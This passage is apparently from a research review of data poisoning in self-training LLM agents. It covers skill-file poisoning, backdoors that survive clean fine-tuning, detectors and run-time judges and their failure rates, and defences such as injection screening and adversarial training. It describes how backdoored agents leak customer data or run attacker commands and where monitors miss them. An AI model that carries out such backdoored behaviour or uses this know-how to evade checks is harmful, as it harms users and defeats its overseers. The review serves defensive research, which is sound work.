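The evidence for weights is also thin. Their main source for the claim that an injection infects a model, persists and reinforces itself is a paper called *Zombie Agents*. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that write their own tools, classifies *Zombie Agents* as an attack on an agent's memory. Stored memories can persist and reinforce themselves, but the agent reads them as text, so they are little evidence of what happens in gradient updates.

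Lin and colleagues also kept the model's weights fixed in their own case studies, which tested two open-source assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw, both running on GPT-5. Hermes has a background process that reviews conversations and writes new skill files from them without asking for approval. The researchers prepared 40 attack scenarios, covering sabotage, leaks of system secrets, loss of service and invasions of privacy, and ran each three times. All 40 left a harmful skill on disk when they went through the background process. A security scanner blocked only one when they went through the normal installation route. OpenClaw stored none of them, because it queues proposed changes for the user to approve.

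These results show how much depends on the step between experience and storage, but the researchers didn't measure whether the harmful behaviour became more common over successive rounds. They counted an attack as persistent if the file was there afterwards. They counted a proposal in OpenClaw's queue as blocked, which assumes that the user would have rejected it. They also contradict themselves about the scanner, crediting it in the conclusion with blocking five of eight payloads.

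### Poison that builds up during training

The idea that a model can poison itself with its own output is older than today's agents. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), Nicholas Carlini attacked image classifiers that learn from a few labelled pictures and many more unlabelled ones, whose labels they guess during training. He added only unlabelled pictures, amounting to 0.1% of the dataset. They formed a gradual series from a picture that already had the label he wanted to the picture he wanted misclassified. The classifier passed the label along the series, with each guess supporting the next. Training methods that produced more accurate classifiers were also more vulnerable.

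In Carlini's experiments, the model's own guesses did spread the error, but the attacker had to supply a series of intermediate cases for it to spread through, and no verifier checked the guesses. An agent's verifier has a chance to stop the error from spreading, and a hijacked run doesn't come with a series of intermediate cases.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tests what happens when a language model's training data is poisoned at more than one stage. The researchers trained one Llama model and three Qwen models with supervised fine-tuning, then on preference data using either DPO or PPO. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which here trained the model against a learned reward model. The attacker could poison either stage or both, and wanted the finished model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present.

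When the attacker poisoned only the first stage, clean training in the second brought the attack success rate close to zero. Poisoning both stages was much more effective. In the smallest Qwen model, an attacker who poisoned only the DPO stage had to poison 2% of the preference data to reach 100% success. When 0.5% of the refusal examples in the first stage were also poisoned, about 1% of the preference data came close to that. Under PPO, poisoning only the first stage had little effect, as did poisoning only the preference data, even at 5%, but doing both restored the backdoor.

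A page that stays online resembles the attacker who poisons both stages, because it supplies new poison in each round of training. Someone who hijacks a few runs and then disappears is more like the attacker who poisons only the first stage. The results therefore support Lin and colleagues' concern about a persistent source of poison more than their claim that one temporary signal is enough. The attacker wrote the poison for each stage separately, so the experiments don't show a loop in which poison from one stage produces the poison for the next. They also leave out GRPO, which the researchers argue is robust to poisoned preference data.

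### Agents that rewrite their own skill files

Several research groups have measured poisoning in agents that learn by editing their skill files, the written procedures they load for later tasks. A language model called the evolver reads the records of recent runs and decides what to add to the files. The weights stay fixed, and the evolver's decisions replace the training update.

Very few poisoned records may be enough to corrupt a skill file. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, attacked SkillClaw, a system that pools sessions from many users. Each batch of 30 records included three from the attacker, in which an unwanted step appeared to help complete the task. Across six language models, the evolver wrote the unwanted behaviour into the skill file in 546 of 600 trials. A single poisoned record was much less effective. Chen and colleagues suggest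 that the evolver can dismiss one odd case as an accident but treats several consistent ones as experience to learn from. Adding clean records gave little protection, since three poisoned records in a batch of 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack under conditions that favoured the attacker. They switched off SkillClaw's optional quality judge and verifier, ran only one cycle of skill writing, and counted an attack as successful if the behaviour appeared in the file, without having an agent act on it. The same attack succeeded in 369 of 600 trials on Trace2Skill, a system with separate analysts for successful and failed runs.

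In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) got a very different result on Trace2Skill. They tried the attack nine times, and the system rejected every attempt. If the true success rate were 61.5%, as in Chen and colleagues' trials, the chance of nine failures in a row would be about 1 in 5,000, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues required the complete target behaviour to appear in the finished skill, which may be a stricter standard, and they were comparing the attack with a new one of their own. Whatever the reason, the two results differ too much to give a reliable estimate of the attack's success rate.

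Their own attack reached 95.71% without putting anything malicious in the runs. It selects genuinely successful runs in which some behaviour was appropriate, adds notes crediting that behaviour for the success, and leads the evolver to recommend that behaviour where it is harmful. Every record passes verification because every task was done correctly. A verifier can't filter out this poison by checking the runs one at a time, since the error lies in the general rule the evolver draws from them.

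An attacker may not need to supply any records. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) tested an attacker who could only submit requests, as an ordinary user can. The agent produced the poisoned records by carrying out those requests, and the evolver turned the records into a rule that applied only when a trigger was present. Across two systems and four language models, the average attack success rate ranged from 45.6% to 70.6%. Skills evolved without an attack never performed the attacker's action in the comparison that included them.

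These studies show how poison gets into a skill file, and *EVOMAL* examines what happens afterwards. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested keep a library of small programs and look up similar ones as examples when they write a new one. The attacker adds a few malicious programs to the library and does nothing more. Across six language models and 153 software tasks, the agents copied the malicious code into a new program in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. The libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious programs as the attacker had planted.

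In a five-round test, Wu and colleagues then removed the planted programs and let the agents continue. Three of the six models stayed infected because their own copies were still in the library. In the fifth round, the agent using Qwen3 was still writing new malicious programs in 68% of tasks. The infection didn't last with the other three models.

Copying also depended on features that the attacker built into the planted programs to encourage it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the malicious code in 41.8% of tasks with these features and in 11.1% without them.

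### From text files to weights

Infection spreads differently in a loop that retrieves from a library than in one that trains the model, so the 68% shouldn't be read as a forecast for self-training. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the model never changes, so its compliance, meaning its readiness to copy what it reads, stays fixed. Exposure rises because each copy adds to the malicious material in the library, making later tasks more likely to retrieve some. When training changes the weights, compliance can rise, but exposure stays the same unless the agent also plants the attacker's text somewhere. If the original source is removed, the copies in a library can still produce new copies, whereas a model that has learned to obey a certain web page would stop generating poisoned traces. The backdoor would remain in its weights, however, and could be activated again if the trigger returned.

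An attack through a text file also needs more steps to succeed than an attack through the model's weights. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates four: the evolver must write the malicious rule, the agent must load the file that contains it, the agent must follow the rule, and following it must have the intended effect. In one test, revising the attack raised the rate at which the evolver wrote the rule from 40% to 80%, but the agent then never loaded the file. Weights need no loading step because the model uses them for every output, though whether the learned action appears still depends on the input.

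On the other hand, an evolver interprets a record before using it to update a skill file, and can refuse to learn from it. In Zhang and colleagues' preliminary tests of two earlier attacks on two systems, 24 of 36 attempts ended in safety rejections. Fine-tuning has no such check after the verifier, so it trains the model to copy an accepted action whatever the action means. However, poisoning a model through fine-tuning takes more examples. The τ-Bench backdoor needed about 100 poisoned samples to work reliably, while three records were often enough for SkillClaw's evolver, which can write a general rule after reading a handful of cases.

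The importance of consistent repetition is the finding most likely to carry over from evolvers to training, since imitation also works best for the attacker when the action follows the trigger every time. The role of success should also carry over, because both kinds of system learn from runs that seem to have gone well, and neither has an easy way to identify which steps were responsible. The exact rates are unlikely to carry over, because an evolver either writes a rule or leaves it out, while training adjusts a probability based on both the runs that obeyed the attacker and the runs that resisted.

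Some systems, such as SkillRL and Skill-SD, use skill files while also training a model's weights. Chen and colleagues exclude these systems from their claims. In such a system, a poisoned file could make the agent misbehave in many runs, the verifier could accept those runs, and training could build the behaviour into the weights. Exposure and compliance would then rise together, and deleting the file would no longer remove the behaviour.

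## Why the poisoning is hard to detect and remove

Once training has built the attacker's behaviour into a model's weights, the developer can't remove it by deleting a file. Testing might reveal the behaviour, and further training on clean runs might gradually remove it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes persistence, which is how well a poisoning survives further training, new tasks and defences, from stealthiness, which is how well it escapes detection. A poisoning may have one property without the other, so a backdoor that is easy to find may still be very hard to train out.

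### What clean training does to a backdoor

Clean data without the trigger can affect a backdoor only indirectly, because the same weights produce both the normal behaviour and the malicious one.

A rough formula shows how large this indirect effect is. Let L_b be the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's action as the correct answer, so that L_b rises as the backdoor weakens. One small step of clean training changes it by about

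ΔL_b ≈ −η × |g_b| × |g_c| × cos φ

where η is the step size, g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, and φ is the angle between them. (A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way.) If the two gradients point in opposing directions, cos φ is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, clean training leaves it alone, and if they point the same way, clean training strengthens it.

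The length of g_c also matters, and it shrinks as the model gets better at the clean tasks. A model that already handles ordinary pages well has little left to learn from them, so training on more of them barely changes its weights.

### Clean fine-tuning of poisoned agents

Boisvert and colleagues found that fine-tuning backdoored agents on clean data did not remove the backdoor. For τ-Bench, they used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, of which only 70 were airline customer-service runs and the rest were general examples of tool use. The attack still succeeded in more than 90% of test tasks. For WebArena, they reused the original browsing data with the poisoned samples removed, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Task success rose at first, so the agents were learning from the clean data without losing the backdoor.

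The formula suggests that the WebArena test is a weak defence. The model already behaved properly on the clean originals of the poisoned samples, so training on them again gave it very little to correct. Boisvert and colleagues, however, call the test a strong defence because it shows the model legitimate behaviour in a familiar setting.

The starting models were also much more heavily poisoned than a model in a self-training loop is likely to be. The poison rate was 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, although a few per cent is enough for a near-perfect attack on familiar tasks. Heavier poisoning makes a backdoor more likely to work in new domains. After training on poisoned retail tasks, a seven-billion-parameter model leaked data in 98% of triggered airline tasks at a poison rate of 50%, and in 82% at a rate of 5%. For a three-billion-parameter model, leakage fell from 55% at the higher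 rate to 1% at the lower one. Boisvert and colleagues did not repeat the clean fine-tuning on lightly poisoned models. A backdoor that barely works in a new domain might not survive clean fine-tuning on tasks from that domain.

The clean training on τ-Bench was also gentle. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a tenth of the rate used to install the backdoor, and it made two passes through the data instead of five. If the number of updates times the learning rate is a fair measure of how far training can move the weights, even the largest clean run could move them only about a twentieth as far as the original training did. A variant used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It used the higher learning rate but at most 1,000 clean examples, and the attack success rate was 100%. The WebArena test appears to have used a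 normal learning rate, so its result is more convincing on this point.

### Survival through a whole training pipeline

Concern about backdoors that outlast safety training goes back mainly to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), whose models wrote exploitable code when a trigger was present. According to Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a range of safety-training methods failed to remove this behaviour. However, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues had deliberately fine-tuned the backdoors into the *Sleeper Agents* models, so the result did not show whether a backdoor would also last if an outsider planted it with a small amount of poisoned data.

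*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes closer to an answer. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents through supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of responses, and RLVR on 200 shell tasks, all using only clean data. An attack succeeded if the agent issued a command that would fetch and run the attacker's code.

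The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker must plant where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table gives results for poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. The first three columns of figures show the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, and the last shows the share of single attempts that did.

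| Trigger | Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After RLVR | After RLVR, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
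| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Preference training had almost no effect on the backdoors. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reduced the rare-string backdoors by roughly a quarter to a half but left the strongest backdoor intact. This supports the argument, which Boisvert and colleagues made but did not test, that rewarding outcomes would be unlikely to remove a backdoor. The clean tasks didn't contain the trigger, so no reward depended on how the model responded to it.

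In the largest model, the backdoor must have worked fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on the rest. If the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of triggering the command on every prompt, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Results also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed. For the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger, the three runs ended at between 24% and 84%.

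Larger models kept the backdoor better, and the researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but they are extrapolating from models whose sizes differ by less than a factor of seven.

The evidence that the poisoning survives at very low doses is much weaker than the headline claim suggests. The researchers report that the attack still worked when only 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, was poisoned. This result comes from a single training run of the largest model, which produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string and in about 0.07% of single attempts. The attack worked slightly less often, on 0.8% of prompts, in a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents, so chance plays a large part in these figures. With 250 poisoned documents, none of the models tested ever produced the command.

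The form of the poison matters even more for a self-training loop. When the poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the largest model ended at 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. A hijacked run resembles these conversations, which lasted badly, because it is also an example of behaviour rather than a statement of fact. But the conversations used different chat formats from the finished agent and came at the start of a long training process, while a hijacked run has exactly the agent's format and enters near the end. Neither 92.7% nor 3.2% is therefore a good estimate for hijacked runs.

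Clean training can even make a backdoor more effective. In the largest model, the file-path attack succeeded on 30% of prompts after pretraining and on 92% after supervised fine-tuning, because the model first had to learn to act as an agent. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning would have seen a much weaker attack.

### Backdoors that fade

Some backdoors weaken with further training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, fine-tuned backdoored Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on clean data from the attacked task, then on data from different tasks. Established attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds. In one comparison, fine-tuning on clean examples of a sentiment-classification task reduced an attack's success rate from 100% to 70%.

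They attribute this to the angle between the backdoor's gradient and the clean task's gradient. The cosine was 0.20 for the backdoor that fell to 70%. They then designed a trigger whose gradient aligned better with the clean task's, with a cosine of 0.60, and this backdoor stayed at 100% after the same training.

The simple formula holds only for small steps. By that formula, clean training should have strengthened the first backdoor slightly, because its cosine of 0.20 is positive. But Cui and colleagues derive a bound on the backdoor's loss with a further term that grows with the square of the distance the weights move. When the cosine is small, this term can outweigh the predicted strengthening. They measured the cosine only at the model's final layer, and this comparison covers one task, so the cosine is a rough guide to which backdoors will last.

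Cui and colleagues' own attack kept more than 99% of its effect, but designing such a trigger requires computing gradients on the developer's model, which someone who plants text on web pages can't do. Backdoors from hijacked runs are therefore probably more like the ordinary ones that faded, although nobody in these studies tested that directly. Cui and colleagues also found that training methods meant to stop a model from forgetting old tasks helped their backdoor survive. This is a problem for developers who train in many rounds and want to keep earlier gains.

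How easily training removes a backdoor also seems to depend on what the backdoor does. Clean preference training nearly eliminated a backdoor from the first stage in the experiments of *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, but it had no effect on the backdoor in the command-line agents. The first backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and training that discourages harmful replies could counteract this even if the training data doesn't contain the trigger. The second made an agent issue a shell command, which has little to do with the conversations in ordinary safety data. Leaking a customer's details through a normal tool call is closer to the second case.

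A developer can also train against hidden behaviour more directly with targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its internal activity. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this method made backdoors easier to remove from the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger.

A developer who removes the parts of a model that best detect a trigger might still leave the backdoor working. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with one and eight billion parameters switch from English to French or German. The study broke the models' internal activity into separate features and looked for those that responded to the known triggers. Many did so reliably, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching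 off features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds, could stop it.

These fine-tuning tests all use later training data that doesn't contain the trigger, but a self-training loop's data will contain it if the agent keeps visiting the attacker's pages.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

A developer who isn't looking for a backdoor will mostly see that training improved the model. Boisvert and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model completed 23% of retail tasks before fine-tuning, 35% to 39% after fine-tuning on hand-poisoned data, and 42% after fine-tuning on clean data. All six poisoned models in this comparison, which covered two model sizes and three poison rates, scored two to seven points below their clean counterparts. But most of these gaps are within the margin of error, and a developer would rarely have a clean counterpart to compare with.

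The command-line agents showed no such drop in performance. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

The malicious behaviour also rarely appears without the trigger. The finished command-line agents never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of 300 trigger-free prompts. On other trigger-free prompts, they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Even at 0.06%, a developer would need nearly 1,200 attempts for a 50% chance of seeing it at least once. Adding more ordinary test tasks is therefore an inefficient way to look for a trigger that the attacker chose because it is rare.

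A test on the live web could happen to include the attacker's page. But if the test checks only whether the agent finished its task, it will pass the run for the same reason the verifier did during training. Forbidden actions are also hard to find in the test logs, because a call that sends data to an outside service can be legitimate in one task and a leak in another.

### Signs inside the model

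Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned examples can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". Researchers have therefore looked for subtler traces in the model's weights or internal activity.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts from the change that fine-tuning makes:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

The method reduces this change to a few main directions and measures how strongly the model's activity lines up with them during clean tasks. It then flags any later task where this measurement falls outside the normal range. Ideally, the directions belonging to a backdoor stay inactive until the trigger appears.

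When Boisvert and colleagues tried the detector on their backdoored agents, it caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks. The difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates was therefore 0.03 on τ-Bench and zero on WebArena, so the perfect detection rate means very little.

Boisvert and colleagues blame the detector's calibration data, the clean tasks that define the normal range. For τ-Bench, these were mostly general examples of tool use, so legitimate airline tasks looked abnormal. This explains the WebArena result less well, because the detector still flagged everything there after they calibrated it on 10,000 browsing traces from the same environment.

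A developer with a self-training loop has many recent runs of the tasks the agent performs, which should help calibrate a detector more accurately. However, hijacked runs among them would widen the range the detector treats as normal. Comparing the model's weights only with those from the previous round would also miss a backdoor that both versions contain.

Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, have done much better on models built in the style of *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe would rank a randomly chosen case of imminent misbehaviour above a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting examples that did not include the trigger. The paper cautions that the signal may disappear in another family of models, or in a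 backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. A statistic computed from the weights ranks every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The two models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards.

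The method failed on eight models trained with a penalty that disguised the trigger, although the trigger still ranked first at some of the places the method examined. Khilar diagnoses this failure but doesn't fix it. The failure matters less for self-training, since someone who only plants text on web pages can't add a penalty to the developer's training. A bigger problem may be that some triggers are long passages of ordinary prose, and identifying one common word from such a passage wouldn't tell the developer much.

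### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner recovers triggers by running the model. Language models memorise some of their training data, so a poisoned model may reproduce parts of the poisoned examples when it generates text freely. The scanner collects this text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them as possible triggers by how much they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier words.

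*Compositional Threat Analysis* summarises the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. At Cursor's pace of one training cycle every five hours, even a 5% rate would mean a false alarm about every four days.

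The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this premise on a backdoor triggered by a theme and tone instead of a fixed string. Only one of 512 free generations related to the theme, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered one backdoor and only the scanner's first step, but it shows that such triggers may rarely appear.

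Poisoned traces may be even harder for scanners to recover. If the developer trains only on the model's own output, as *WebResearcher* did, the model may be unlikely to reproduce a trigger that was in a web page, however well it learned the response. None of the scanner results cover this case, which could be the usual one in a self-training loop.

A tester may not need the exact trigger, however. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other trigger words also produced harmful responses in backdoored seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. The file-path backdoor worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. But replacing the rare string with a neutral identifier almost never produced the command, so a guess has to be fairly close. An attacker who controls training can also train a model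 so that near misses don't activate the backdoor.

The methods require quite different things of a developer:

| Method | What the developer needs in advance | What the developer need not know |
|---|---|---|
| *Watch the Weights* | Weights from before and after fine-tuning, and representative clean tasks | The trigger or the behaviour |
| Linear probes | Access to internal activity, and pairs of contrasting examples | The trigger, if the pairs are generic |
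| Khilar's statistic | The fine-tuned weights | The trigger, or whether there is a backdoor |
| Microsoft's scanner | Access to the model's outputs and attention | The trigger or the behaviour |
| Antoun and colleagues' features | The trigger itself | Which internal features respond to it |

### Judges at run time

A developer can also monitor the agent's actions without identifying the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues tested three models from the GPT-5 family as judges of the backdoored agents' actions.

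| Judge | Attacks caught, WebArena | False alarms, WebArena | Attacks caught, τ-Bench | False alarms, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 0% | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 0% | 23% | 34% |

As a judge, GPT-5 mini made no errors on WebArena, but on τ-Bench it flagged most of the harmless cases and none of the attacks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context. A browsing agent has little reason to send its user's goal to an outside address, so the action stands out. Customer-service agents routinely handle names, addresses and payment details, so a judge can't recognise a leak without seeing what the customer asked for.

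The judges' instructions also differed. Those for WebArena listed attempts to send data out as something to look for, but those for τ-Bench did not, even though the attack was again a data leak. This could account for some of the poor results, and it would be easy to fix. The τ-Bench percentages are also consistent with very small samples, as few as eight attacks for GPT-5 nano and 13 for GPT-5. They support the conclusion that the three judges were unreliable on τ-Bench, but not a ranking of them. It is also unclear why the full GPT-5 caught so much less than the smaller versions on WebArena. The models date from 2025, and newer ones given the full run and a better prompt may do much better.

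Two smaller guardrail models, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, had little effect, though both ended a task when they detected something suspicious. On the most heavily poisoned WebArena agent, Granite Guardian reduced the attack success rate from 100% to about 95%, and LlamaFirewall reduced it to about 94%. On the corresponding τ-Bench agent, the rate stayed at 100% with either model.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* nevertheless recommends monitoring the agent's actions as the more practical defence, because the agent has to carry out the attacker's action whatever the trigger looks like. This argument is strongest for the attack in that paper, a command that downloads and runs unknown code, because a developer could block such commands or hold them for approval in almost any task. It is weaker when the agent leaks data through a tool it needs for its normal work, since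 the developer can't simply block the tool.

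## Keeping hijacked runs out of the training data

Removing a backdoor after training is slow and unreliable, so a developer would do better to keep hijacked runs out of the training data to begin with. Out of N runs, the number of poisoned traces that get in is

N × e × c × a_h

which comes to 120 in the running example of 20,000 runs. Halving the exposure rate e, the compliance rate c or the acceptance rate a_h would leave 60. A developer can lower e by controlling what the agent reads, c by training the agent to ignore injections, and a_h by checking runs for more than task success.

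### Controlling what the agent reads

The surest way to lower exposure is to collect runs where strangers can't write anything. The developer hosts a copy of a shop or a codebase on its own machines and cuts off the network. WebArena's sites are such copies, and Boisvert and colleagues inserted their injections into them with a testing framework.

A snapshot of real web pages is a weaker version of the same idea, because it will include any injection that was on a page when the developer saved it. But a snapshot doesn't change, so the developer only has to inspect each page once. If 20,000 runs open ten pages each, those 200,000 page views might cover only 5,000 different pages. The developer can also repeat a suspicious run exactly, which is often impossible on the live web. However, any injection the inspection misses will be there in every round of training.

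Both arrangements make training less realistic. Live sites change their layouts, sell out of products and require logins, and an agent trained only on frozen copies may handle these situations badly. Some loops can't use copies. Cursor, for example, trains Composer on live sessions because it wants the reactions of real users, and those users bring their own files.

A developer who needs live pages can use a classifier to screen them for injected instructions before the agent reads them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested several classifiers on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while an attacker plants text in what they read. With a small Qwen3 model as the agent, a classifier called PIGuard cut the average success rate of five standard attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. PIGuard discards everything it flags, including data the agent needs,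 so the agent completed the user's task in only 33.8% of attacked runs, down from 44.5%. That drop would be serious in a finished product, but it matters little when collecting training data, where it means losing some of the 2% of runs that meet an injection. PIGuard can also interfere with clean tasks. Completion of these fell from 40.2% to 35.1% with a Llama model, although it rose slightly with the Qwen model. PIGuard also let more attacks through on a second benchmark.

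A closed environment keeps hijacked runs out of the training data, but it also keeps out runs in which the agent reads an injection, ignores it and earns a reward for finishing the task. Closing the environment therefore doesn't make the agent any better at resisting the injections it will still encounter when customers use it. This gives the developer a reason to add some injections deliberately.

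### Training agents to resist injections

In this kind of training, the developer plants injections in simulated tasks and rewards the agent for ignoring them. The reward that He and colleagues use is

R = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that does both gets nothing, and so does one that simply stops.

Imitation can also teach a model to resist injections. The developer records what the agent does on a clean page, inserts an injection into the page, and trains the model to take the same actions anyway. This gives the model examples of ignoring an injection, which ordinary clean data lacks.

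Both methods need a large supply of injections that work, and developers often train another model to write them. On 560 practice tasks, He and colleagues compared two such generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against the small Qwen3 model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.8% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.4%. But the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks hijacked an agent trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's injections on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for one trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, since a generator that finds one trick can reword it thousands of times.

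The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the percentages make it look. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. In the other three comparisons, the gap was only one or two tasks, and one of those comparisons favoured PISmith. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a large number of successful attacks doesn't guarantee good training data.

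PIPETTE, the method that He and colleagues propose, rewards the generator for finding new kinds of attack. A language model describes how each successful injection misled the agent, and software breaks the descriptions down into a small set of recurring strategies. The generator gets a higher reward for a new injection if the known strategies don't explain it well.

The agent then learns to make two checks before each action: whether the latest observation contains any instruction, and whether the planned action serves a goal the user authorised. A judge model rewards it for making them. PIPETTE also scores each token y_j of the agent's output separately, with

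r(y_j) = log [π(y_j | told to ignore the injection) / π(y_j | told to follow it)]

Both probabilities come from the model in training, with an extra instruction added to its input. A token gets a positive score if it is more likely when the model is told to ignore the injection. The software clips this score and adds it to the advantage of the whole run. Scoring each token separately addresses the weakness that let unwanted phrases spread in the decentralised experiments, where a single score covered every token of a response.

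He and colleagues tested the hardened agents against two programs that rewrite an injection over about 250 attempts. TAP explores a branching tree of rewrites, and GENETIC evolves a population of them. The figures are the share of 40 tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Agent | Training against injections | TAP | GENETIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | None added | 7.5% | 17.5% |
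| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | None added | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | None added | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

These are large improvements, and the hardened agents still completed about as many clean tasks as the originals. Plain imitation on the same injections, by contrast, cut the Llama model's completion rate from 40.2% to 29.9%. The samples are small, however, and four successes in 40 are consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 23%. The attacks also ran on a model with only four billion parameters, and a better-funded attacker may succeed more often. On the other hand, the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked.

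The more important gap for poisoning is that both programs stopped at their first success, so the results don't show how often the successful text would work if the agent encountered it again. Stealing data once takes one successful attempt, but poisoning a model requires the agent to obey perhaps a hundred times. If the text worked nearly every time, training would have reduced the number of tasks an attacker can use without making the agent less likely to obey on the rest.

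OpenAI has done this kind of training at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacking model that trained against several defending models while they trained against it. The attacker was rewarded for valid hijackings, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI then used the attacker's injections to train GPT-5.6. In a later exercise on scenarios not used in training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts.

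On harder sets of held-out attacks, GPT-5.6 succeeded only 50% to 89% of the time. Some of the failures are grading errors, because noisy labels keep any model from reaching 100% on some sets. All the figures come from OpenAI, and in the exercise with the 4% result, the attacker was the same model whose injections had trained the defender. A different attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

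In the running example, 400 runs meet an injection. If these failure rates were compliance rates, the verifier would accept about 10 poisoned traces at 4%, 26 at 11% and 120 at 50%. Ten is far fewer than the number that created a backdoor on τ-Bench, but at the same 4% rate, a loop that collected ten times as many runs would accept 96. Poisoned traces would still be a very small share of the training data, so the danger would depend on whether their number or their share matters more.

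An agent's resistance to injections also has to last through later rounds of training. He et al. note that agents hardened by cruder methods can learn to give up whenever a page looks suspicious. A verifier that checks only whether the task was completed would reject those runs, so later rounds would train the caution away. An agent that ignores the injection and finishes the task doesn't have this problem, because its runs pass the verifier.

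### Scoring security along with success

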